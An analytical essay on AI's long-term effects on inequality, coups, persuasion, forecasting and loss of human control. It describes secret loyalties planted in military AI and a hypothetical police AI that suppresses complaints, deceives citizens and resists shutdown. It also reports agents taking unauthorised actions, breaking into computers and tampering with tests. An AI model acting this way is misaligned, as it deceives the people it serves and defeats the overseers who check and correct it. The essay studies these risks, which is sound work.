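Verification is less likely to emerge as a by-product, because companies rarely need to prove to a foreign government what their systems won't do. The commitment problem depends on this kind of proof, so the 2022 judgement still seems right, though not by a wide margin. The US–China dialogue is a real step in the other direction, but by November 2026 it had led to a channel with unclear rules and a promise that neither side had published in writing. An agreement that each side could check would be much better evidence that the trend had changed.

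## Power and inequality

Clarke and Whittlestone expect AI to shift both wealth and political power, but they find it unclear whether society will become more or less equal, and for how long. The answer may differ for income, ownership and political power, since a highly paid surgeon may own little and a wealthy heir may have no say over the law. A country could also win an AI race while most of its citizens became poorer.

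Power and wealth are still far from maximally concentrated. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the three richest men hold over $1 trillion and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But global income inequality is falling, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%.

### How wages could fall in a richer country

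Labour's share is the fraction of output that goes to wages. The rest goes to the owners of capital. Suppose a country produces $100 million a year and labour's share is 60%. If AI triples output to $300 million but labour's share falls to 5%, total wages fall from $60 million to $15 million, while income from capital rises from $40 million to $285 million.

The effect on each household depends on who owns the capital and on taxes. Suppose 1,000 households all earn the same wage, and 100 of them own all the capital. In the last two rows of the table, the government taxes income from capital and shares the revenue equally among all the households.

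| | Each of 900 worker households | Each of 100 owner households |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $460,000 |
| After AI, no redistribution | $15,000 | $2,865,000 |
| After AI, 16% tax | $60,600 | $2,454,600 |
| After AI, 58% tax | $180,300 | $1,377,300 |

A 16% tax is enough to leave the workers no poorer than before. A 58% tax is needed to make everyone about three times richer. Wider ownership of capital could also protect workers. If the 900 worker households had owned 20% of the capital all along, their incomes would have risen from about $69,000 to about $78,000 without any tax.

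### Would labour's share really collapse?

Many economists doubt that accumulating more capital will raise capital's share of income. Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below one, so firms can't easily replace workers with machines. For example, a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. More capital then makes capital cheaper and labour more valuable, so labour's share of income rises.

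In the formula that Trammell and Korinek use, labour's share of output depends heavily on this elasticity. If output starts at 100 with a labour share of 60%, and the amount of capital then increases ninefold, labour's share rises to 93% with an elasticity of 0.5 but falls to 33% with an elasticity of 2. Total wages rise in both cases, from 60 to about 144 and 108 respectively, so a falling share doesn't by itself make workers poorer.

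Wages would fall from 60 to 15 only if AI took over work that previously needed people, rather than just giving them more equipment. Paul Krugman notes that the economist David Ricardo came to believe that machinery was having this kind of effect during the Industrial Revolution. Economists still debate whether Ricardo was right, partly because the data from the period are poor.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell accepts the standard view that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. He cites a review of 2,419 estimates that found strong evidence for this in the United States. But he argues that those estimates describe machines that need people to operate them, and that sufficiently advanced robots won't.

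The old estimates neither support nor refute this, because nobody has observed such robots. If even a few essential tasks still needed people, labour's share of income could stay steady or rise, for the same reason that bottlenecks limit growth. A share of 5% is therefore best read as a consequence of nearly complete automation, not as a forecast for an economy in which AI does half the work.

### Could AI make incomes more equal?

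Clarke and Whittlestone had particular difficulty finding literature on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. They mention that poverty has fallen with economic growth in developing countries, and that AI might help detect discrimination, for example in who sees a job advertisement.

In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) reviewed 768 studies of well-being, nearly all from before 2025. Of the studies on inequality, 57% were mainly negative about AI's effects, while 55% of the studies on income were mainly positive. These findings are compatible, since everyone's income can rise while the gap between rich and poor widens. Over half of the well-being studies were conceptual, so the findings reflect what researchers expect more than what they have measured.

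Some of the best evidence that AI may narrow inequality comes from workplace experiments. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Noy and Zhang suggesting that AI helps novices and weaker performers most. For example, if a weak writer's output rises from 50 to 80 and a strong writer's from 100 to 110, the gap shrinks from 50 to 30.

But a smaller gap in performance doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in pay, and it isn't evidence about the gap between workers and owners. An employer who finds that novices can now do an expert's job might pay the expert less. Pay would then be more equal among workers, but the savings would go to shareholders. The finding also concerns AI that assists people, so it may not hold for AI that replaces them.

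### Ownership and the inequality spiral

If nearly all income came from capital, income would become about as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell puts the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, and automation adds little to the value of an ordinary house.

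Trammell suggests that full automation could produce an income Gini of around 0.95 even if inequality then stopped growing. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality might well keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and can earn higher returns. If one family's wealth grows at 6% a year and another's at 4%, the ratio between them increases almost sevenfold in a century. In an economy where the rates were 30% and 20%, it would increase about 3,000-fold.

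In the past, several things interrupted the concentration of wealth. Extra capital pushed returns down and wages up, wars and reckless heirs destroyed fortunes, and founders of new companies overtook old families. Trammell expects AI to weaken these checks. If AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, for instance, most new fortunes will go to people who already own AI systems. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and put underused labour to work.

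This argument also depends on political assumptions. TheZvi lists several in *Dos Capital*, including that governments respect property claims at any scale and don't redistribute much, and that people can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems far outthink them. A claim to most of the world's robots is worth little if nobody will enforce it. AI could also help small savers by making it easier to pool their money or judge what a private company is worth. Trammell thinks this would at most narrow the gap in returns.

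### Feedback towards monopoly

Clarke and Whittlestone describe a feedback loop that could concentrate ownership in a few companies. A company with more data, computing power and talent builds better products, wins more customers, and can then afford more of all three.

Feedback doesn't always lead to monopoly. Suppose two companies have 60% and 40% of a market. If each gets new resources in proportion to its sales, and those resources have proportional effects, the split stays at 60–40. If the ratio between their shares instead grows by half every year, the leader has 92% after five years. The gap may close if the follower can cheaply copy what the leader discovers.

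*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. Luna Carmeno and colleagues report that rising costs have also made it harder for universities and small organisations to take part in frontier research. The industry is very concentrated, but having three competing companies is still quite different from having a monopoly. The 88% figure also covers only one market, and it doesn't show whether the leader is extending its lead or who controls the computing power.

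A lead could also last for reasons unrelated to better products. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company might file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its temporary influence to shape regulations in its favour. A rival that had caught up technically might still be unable to compete.

### Taxes, shares and the windfall clause

Full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect. Governments today hesitate to tax high earners heavily because they want people to work hard and start companies. Trammell points out that this reason would no longer apply if machines did both.

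Taxing capital is difficult because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. Trammell calculates that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and after one year if it earns 100%. Countries could agree on a common tax, but a country that stayed out might attract so much capital that it outgrew all those trying to punish it. Taxing capital would also slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend much more on saving.

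Land can't move abroad, so taxing it avoids this problem, but it wouldn't raise enough. If natural resources earned 5% of income in the example above, even taxing all of that income would bring each worker household to $30,000, half of what it earned before AI. Trammell sees more promise in taxing large inheritances. People would have spent about half of the money they leave to their heirs if they had lived longer, so the tax probably discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do.

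Clarke and Whittlestone also suggest studying both wider ownership of companies and land and the "windfall clause". Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for instance more than 1% of world output. The company signs before it knows whether it will ever earn that much, so the promise costs it little at the time.

If a company owed half of any profits above $1 trillion and made $1.5 trillion, it would pay $250 billion, or about $30 for each person on Earth. A much larger windfall would pay for much more, but a company that rich might also be able to ignore its promise, which is the same commitment problem that state A has.

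Shares have an advantage over promises and yearly transfers because they keep producing income unless someone takes them away, but people can sell them. A household that sold its shares in a fully automated economy might never earn enough to buy them back, so Trammell suggests governments might need to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

### Sudden and gradual gains of control

Great wealth doesn't automatically bring political power, but Clarke and Whittlestone see two ways a small group could come to control much of the world. A group could gain power suddenly by developing far more powerful AI than anyone else and using it to dominate the rest. They compare this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which succeeded at least partly because of better technology and strategy. Alternatively, the owners of AI could gradually gain influence as other people's labour lost its value.

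Hadshar's article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a route between these, in which one company or country outgrows everyone else. Suppose a company produces 1% of world output and grows by 50% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would produce half of world output after about 12 years and 99% after about 24. But it would have to keep its monopoly the whole time, and its customers, suppliers and government would all see what was happening.

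The gradual route doesn't require anyone to break the law. Elected governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people work more productively and pay more tax. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, this reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but lobbying could distort them, and voting and lawmaking might be too slow to keep up with the technology.

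Parts of this route may not need advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarianism under different political regimes. It finds the same features in democracies and autocracies, including centralised data, gaps in oversight and too much reliance on automation. It says these features aren't necessarily tied to accurate or advanced systems.

Trammell doubts that citizens must lose power along with their jobs. He argues that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which AI may spread widely, and that societies could find ways to preserve enough of this power for ordinary people to have a say. This isn't very reassuring, since widespread access to engineered pathogens is one of the main proposed routes to catastrophe. A more attractive possibility is that AI spreads political power by making direct democracy practical, for example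 by summarising the views of millions of people and finding proposals that most of them accept. Such tools would help citizens agree on what they want, but rulers could still ignore what citizens want.

### Coups that need fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that rulers will need fewer people to cooperate once AI does these jobs.

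Suppose a plot needs 50 people in key posts, each with an independent 90% chance of cooperating. The chance that all 50 cooperate is about 0.5%. If AI systems that always obey fill 45 of the posts, the chance that the remaining five people cooperate is 59%. But real people don't decide independently, because each watches what the others do. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. The chance that all 50 people cooperate may therefore be higher than 0.5%, in which case AI would remove less protection than this calculation implies.

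The article describes several ways to gain control of military AI:

- An army trains its systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law.
- Someone at an AI company gives a system a secret loyalty, which it passes on to the later systems it helps to build.
- A company or country with much better AI hacks into the systems.

Rival firms are a useful check on secret loyalties in AI systems. An army that buys from several suppliers has some systems that plotters at one firm don't control, and rivals have the skills to look for hidden loyalties in each other's models. Rival firms are a much weaker check on a head of state, who might command every system, whichever company built it.

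Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would give people resisting a power grab capable AI of their own. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) includes competition between open, public and private AI among its checks on power. But downloading a model doesn't give them the chips to run millions of copies, or control of the army's drones. Open models also let more people attempt dangerous things.

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its Claude models. After Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that a federal judge found this to be unlawful retaliation. But in September 2026, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says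 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

Anthropic was free to refuse, and one court protected it from punishment. But the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The kind of restriction that might stop a model from helping with a coup can therefore give a government grounds to replace the model with a more obedient one. The dispute was about procurement, so it is limited evidence about what judges could do once a coup had begun.

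Dependence on foreign chip suppliers would constrain a new regime more than it would hinder the coup itself. A coup can be over in days, and existing chips work for years. But the most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, so a regime in one country would need foreign suppliers to replace or expand its computing power. This constraint would disappear if the regime could automate the whole supply chain at home.

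These checks make a coup by one company look difficult, as long as its rivals have similar capabilities. A coup by a leader who already commands the armed forces is more worrying, because competition and open models do little to prevent it. That risk depends on whether military AI systems follow the law even when a commander breaks it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Even a successful coup would bring control of only one government, which is far from control of the world.

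### When inequality would last

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available corrections would fail. The same standard applies to inequality of income and ownership, and in both cases the explanation must cover each correction separately.

| What can correct inequality | What would stop it from working |
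|---|---|
| Scarce workers get higher wages | Machines can do every job |
| Heirs squander fortunes | Trusts limit what heirs can spend |
| New companies overtake old ones | Existing owners control the AI that starts new companies |
| Voters demand redistribution | Elections lose their influence, or capital moves abroad |
| People strike or revolt | Machines run production and the police |
| Rival countries intervene | One country dominates the rest |

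Full automation threatens several of these at once, which is the best reason to take lasting inequality seriously. But it doesn't by itself take away the vote. In the example, one tax law could make the workers three times richer than before, if the government could enforce it and owners couldn't move their capital.

Suppose each election has a 10% chance of producing a government that redistributes. With an election every four years, the chance of at least one such government within a century is about 93%. If those in power cut the chance per election to 0.1%, the chance over the century falls to about 2.5%. The 93% figure overstates how secure the workers would be, because a later government could reverse the reforms. Still, extreme income inequality is much more likely to last until 2126 if a small group also controls who can change the law.

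## How societies form beliefs and solve problems

Voters who can still change the law also need to know what is going wrong. They depend on their society's epistemic processes, which run from producing information to acting on it. When a new disease appears, for example, a doctor reports strange cases, journalists and officials spread the news, laboratories check it, and a government decides whether to close schools. A mistake at any step could let a small outbreak become a pandemic.

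### How AI could help or harm

AI could help at several of these steps. Researchers have already used machine learning to predict how Zika and Covid-19 would spread, and better systems might catch outbreaks much earlier. AI could also monitor the riskiest biotechnology labs, so that a country could prove to others that its research is safe. Clarke and Whittlestone hope AI reasoning tools will help people make far more progress on hard problems, such as ethics, AI alignment and how groups should make decisions.

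But AI also makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce, and could tailor its arguments to each listener. This can be useful. For example, the New York Times built a chatbot that helped its users persuade people to get vaccinated against Covid-19. But self-interested groups could use similar tools to gain influence or spread harmful ideologies. Even if nobody meant any harm, many groups promoting their own ideas might split society into communities that rarely talk to each other. Algorithms that choose what people see online might have the same effect, by creating "filter bubbles" in which people mostly see what they already agree with. Some researchers think this is already happening.

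People who know about this might stop trusting information in general, which could do more harm than the falsehoods themselves. Suppose 95 of every 100 news stories are true, and a reader who used to believe 90% of them now believes only 60%. If she can't tell which stories are false, she will believe 1.5 fewer false stories and 28.5 fewer true ones. Clarke and Whittlestone think too little trust in public health advice probably contributed to vaccine and mask hesitancy during the Covid-19 pandemic.

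### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

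The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many later returned for a second attempt after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in rating compared with control | AI's lead over them |
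|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

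The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false. A campaign that told its AI to ignore accuracy might therefore lose little or no persuasiveness.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, and AI increased it by about 21p.

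Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability to provide relevant facts quickly can correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Participants then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated. In one experiment, confidence fell 16.8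 points more than in the control group, and the effect had not faded two months later. In another, it fell 12.3 points more.

Those exact figures are no longer reliable. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently. They say a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, they released corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with a summary that still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

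Later experiments are better evidence that the effect is real. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the trial on new participants and found a reduction about 13 points larger than in the control group. They also changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Confidence fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies. These comparisons could easily have missed small differences, but they suggest that most of the effect comes from the facts the AI presents.

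A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), found a smaller effect for conspiracy theories about Covid-19 in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought it was a person. For conspiracy theories in general, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had found no meaningful difference between the AI and person labels in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. In both studies, the effect did not depend on people believing that they were talking to a neutral machine.

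AI can also create false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. It could substantially raise or lower their belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. But a later correction reversed the false beliefs, and telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. So whether these conversations inform or mislead people depends heavily on who trains and instructs the AI.

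Popular chatbots seem to handle propaganda reasonably well in ordinary use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and were less likely than search engines to leave them unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the search engines.

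### Forecasting as a public tool

AI forecasts could warn a society about problems that nobody has noticed yet. *Save 2050* (2026) claims that AI systems now consistently beat the general public in open forecasting tournaments and roughly match active human forecasters, but still trail teams of top professionals. The paper also promotes a worldwide prediction system, so this claim deserves some caution. If it is right, AI has improved quickly since May 2025, when the forecasting platform Metaculus published a result that *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites as "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

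Forecasting the course of science may be harder for AI. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o received the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research. People were better at predicting whether an advance was feasible, how it would work and when it would happen. On timing, they scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the best current systems. Many of the advances had already happened, so people might also have remembered relevant news, even though they were told to skip advances they recognised.

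*Save 2050* puts the cost of a good AI forecast at about one dollar. At that price, a city health department could get weekly forecasts for 50 diseases for $2,600 a year. Anyone can also check a forecaster's record without understanding the reasoning, which gives forecasts an advantage over arguments. If a system gives many events a 70% chance and about 70% of them happen, people have some reason to trust its next forecast. This check works for short-term forecasts, such as next month's flu cases, but not for forecasts about the world in 2126.

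Cheap AI forecasts could also lead more institutions to make the same mistakes. If ten agencies forecast epidemics independently and each has a 10% chance of missing the next one, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten rely on the same AI model, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

### The case that fears of misinformation are overstated

Sceptics argue that the supply of false information was never the main constraint on its influence, because the internet already contained far more falsehoods than anyone could read. Someone who reads 20 articles a day will still read 20 if AI increases the number of false articles from a million to a billion. Her habits, her friends and what she wants to believe determine which 20 she reads, and people who look for false stories often believe them already.

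Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that AI doesn't obviously overcome limited attention or people's existing attitudes. Their participants were paid to have a long conversation, which a campaign would struggle to arrange with millions of voters. If a campaign reached 1% of voters and their ratings changed as much as the participants' did, the average rating across all voters would be about 0.13 points higher at first and 0.02 points higher several months later. A rival campaign using the same AI might cancel out this effect.

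The same constraint limits the benefits. Researchers Bago and Bonnefon, quoted in NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*, say it may be hard to get committed believers to talk to a debunking chatbot at all.

The newer results weaken one part of the sceptical case, the argument that AI would add little because skilled people could already persuade about as well as anyone can. That was a reasonable view, but it is much harder to believe now that AI has beaten champion debaters, at least for text conversations.

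AI may also reach people more easily than fake articles do. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted to influence them would already have an audience. If 30% of voters had one such conversation, all with chatbots that pushed in the same direction, the average rating would still be about 0.6 points higher months later. That might matter in a very close election, although a point on this scale isn't the same as a percentage point of the vote. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect.

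The sceptics still have a good argument against the fear that fake articles will overwhelm the public, but it is weaker against the fear that a few popular chatbots will push many people in the same direction.

### From one person's beliefs to a society's

None of these experiments measures whether a society is getting worse at correcting its errors. A society can hold many false beliefs and still be good at correcting them, if its scientists, journalists, courts and voters keep checking. It could also lose that ability while most people's beliefs were still accurate, and it would notice the loss only when something new went wrong.

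As a simple model, suppose a society corrects 20% of its widespread errors each year. The average error then lasts five years. If the rate fell to 2%, it would last 50 years. The difference matters most before an irreversible decision. If a society has three years to correct a mistaken belief about a dangerous technology, its chance of doing so is about 49% at the higher rate and 6% at the lower one.

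A temporary decline in a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and solve problems could have a long-term impact if it came at the wrong time. Clarke and Whittlestone imagine a pandemic more virulent than Covid-19, in which people spread falsehoods for their own ends, making the outcome much worse. If public trust recovered ten years later, that would not undo the deaths. It is harder to show that a decline would be permanent, because people would have reasons to repair the damage. They might fail if they could no longer agree that anything was wrong, or if a small group controlled the main sources of information and benefited from the errors.

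Several links between the experiments and such a decline are missing, and each would need different evidence.

| What nobody has shown | What would help to show it |
|---|---|
| How often AI tries to persuade people outside experiments, and what this replaces | Records of volunteers' chatbot and news use over several years |
| Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up | A trial that gives people different chatbots for a year and tests their beliefs long afterwards |
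| Whether AI pushes most people in the same direction | Regular checks of what the leading chatbots tell different users about the same question |
| Whether people are losing trust in reliable sources | Surveys that measure trust in reliable and unreliable sources separately |
| Whether institutions correct errors more slowly | Decades of data on how long false claims last before journals, newspapers or agencies correct them |

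The last row matters most for long-term impact, and the 2024 conspiracy trial provides one example of such an observation. The researchers learned of problems in their data and told the journal, the journal warned its readers, and the corrected data appeared about two years after the original paper. Meanwhile, a separate team tested the main finding. If corrections like this began to take ten years, that would be better evidence of decline than any change in how many people believe a particular conspiracy theory. Counting corrections wouldn't be enough, because a rise could mean that researchers were either making more errors or catching more of them.

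## Which values steer the future

A society can be very good at correcting its mistakes and still not choose its direction. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competition has largely determined humanity's path so far, more than deliberate attempts to shape the future. A technology or institution that gives its users an advantage over their rivals will very probably spread, even among people who dislike what it does to their way of life.

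The threat of Western colonisation forced Tokugawa Japan to return to firearms and adopt other Western customs and institutions, which went against the values its elite had held before 1853. As farming spread, farmers could feed larger populations, and they gradually killed off the hunter-gatherers who didn't adapt. After the Industrial Revolution, states that didn't industrialise quickly fell behind those that did.

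Three examples can't show that competition usually wins, and in Japan a deliberate choice did hold for two centuries. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts that treat technology as the main cause of social change. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Both views fit the Japanese case. The rulers could refuse the technology while no rival was close enough to punish them, but they lost that option once foreign warships arrived.

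### How AI could give people more control

AI might make credible commitments possible, which would also weaken competitive pressure. If two countries each spend 5% of their output on weapons only because the other does, a deal they could both trust would save most of that money every year, and their descendants could spend it on whatever they valued. This would be a trajectory change because it would make every later year better.

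AI could also help people work out what to value. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a "Socratic" assistant that would check the facts behind a moral view, clarify its terms, test its logic and point out the user's limitations. Elicit, the 2022 research assistant, already had a "bias buster" tool meant to spot cognitive biases in a user's dilemma. But such an assistant only works for people who want to hear that they may be wrong. Many might prefer one that agrees with them, which would give companies competing for users a reason to sell that kind instead.

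Finally, a catastrophe could end people's control over the future, and AI might help prevent one. For example, it might reduce the danger from climate change by helping power grids rely on wind and solar power.

Whether more control over the future is better depends on whose values guide it and how well those values represent everyone else's interests. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan used their control to preserve an order with samurai at the top, and a peasant might reasonably have preferred a future driven by competition.

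### Systems that learn the wrong goal

People could also lose control because of how developers train AI. Training repeatedly adjusts a system's parameters until the system scores highly on some objective. GPT-3, for example, learned by predicting the next word in text from the internet. A high score shows that a system behaves well on the training data, but many different goals could produce the same score.

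Suppose developers train a system to help a company, but it learns to maximise quarterly revenue instead. While the system is weak, this looks the same as helping the company. A far more capable version could raise the revenue figure by colluding with auditors and fooling the directors. Clarke and Whittlestone think systems may learn such goals by default, because simple goals are easier to learn and plan for than the complicated ones developers have in mind. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans learned to pursue simpler things, such as food and other resources.

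Their main example is an AI police system trained to minimise *reported* crime. The stages below follow their account, with invented numbers for one city.

| Stage | Actual crimes per year | Share reported | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Faster and better policing | 7,000 | 60% | 4,200 |
| The system suppresses complaints | 7,000 | 30% | 2,100 |
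| It also hides its failures and manipulates citizens | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |

Reported crime falls at every stage, so the system keeps improving on its training objective. Actual crime falls at first but later rises, and by the last stage the city has 2,000 more crimes a year than it had after the early improvements.

Going back would also be hard. Suppose the mayor switches the system off and people report 60% of crimes again. Even if the human police are just as good, reported crime jumps from 900 to 5,400, and the mayor seems to have caused a crime wave. The city has few trained officers left because it stopped investing in them. The system might also resist being switched off, since that would raise the reported crime it was trained to keep low.

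The city can't train the system on actual crime, because nobody can observe every crime, but it could survey a random sample of households each year. The survey would probably reveal suppressed complaints, as long as the police system didn't run it. It might not reveal the last stage, if the system could change what residents believed about their own safety. Inspecting the system itself wouldn't solve the problem without a reliable way to check which goal it has learned. Clarke and Whittlestone say some predictive policing software already has a milder version of the problem.

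A failure in one city wouldn't have a long-term impact, because other cities could see what had gone wrong. The larger worry, which Clarke and Whittlestone take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that similar failures happen in policing, business and lawmaking at once. Organisations that kept people in charge would fall behind, and technology companies would lobby against rules that slowed automation. If every city used similar systems, there would be no city without them to compare against.

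By late 2026, the evidence from real systems was mixed. The leading models followed ordinary instructions far better than GPT-3 had. But developers and independent evaluators reported that AI agents sometimes took actions nobody had authorised, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. Evaluators also caught systems raising their scores without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that checked their code.

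None of this is evidence of a stable plan to take control. People also noticed these failures, and developers paused some training in response, which is roughly what Clarke and Whittlestone hoped small "warning shots" might achieve. However, any failures that went unnoticed would not have been reported. The problem Clarke and Whittlestone described in 2022 is still unsolved, and its consequences are no longer merely amusing.

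### Institutions that stop needing people

In the policing example, a system actively deceives people and may fight to stay in place. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence without an abrupt takeover of any kind. They call this gradual disempowerment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people steer them openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
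2. Another reason is that these systems can't function without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
3. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at one task after another, and organisations that don't use it lose out to those that do.
4. Institutions then have less reason to look after people. Votes and purchases also have less effect, because AI systems run processes that voters and customers can't follow.
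5. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. Companies that depend on AI might lobby for laws that favour it, for instance, while AI-made media makes those laws popular.
6. Eventually people can't reverse the process, and may not even be able to secure the resources they need to live.

The fourth step resembles the gradual concentration of power, in which a government stops depending on its citizens' taxes, but Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners and rulers could lose their influence. The main dispute is over whether this is plausible.

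### Would the owners lose control too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay that its author calls "very rough", argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. If they do earn wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which films and news AI produced, because they would be paying for them.

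Defenders of the argument reply that legal ownership may not bring much control. British tax collectors have acted in the monarch's name since the Middle Ages, but the monarch no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend them. Culture also shapes what people want, so customers might end up buying whatever AI-made media had led them to like. The monarchy is an imperfect example, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war, execution and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of control that nobody resisted.

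The critical essay's best point concerns the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies, who number perhaps a few dozen. If their AI systems are aligned and truthful, the systems will warn them before they lose power, and it's hard to see why so few people couldn't agree to prevent it. The critic thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. He or she guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

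In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors answers that good advice might not be enough. If several small states in an arms race each had a perfectly loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to make threats and commitments that rule one out. The co-author isn't certain which would happen, and says it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter at the same time. Nobody has much evidence on this. A few dozen leaders who deal with each other repeatedly should solve such problems more easily than thousands of competing companies would, so the critics seem right about a world with few powerful actors.

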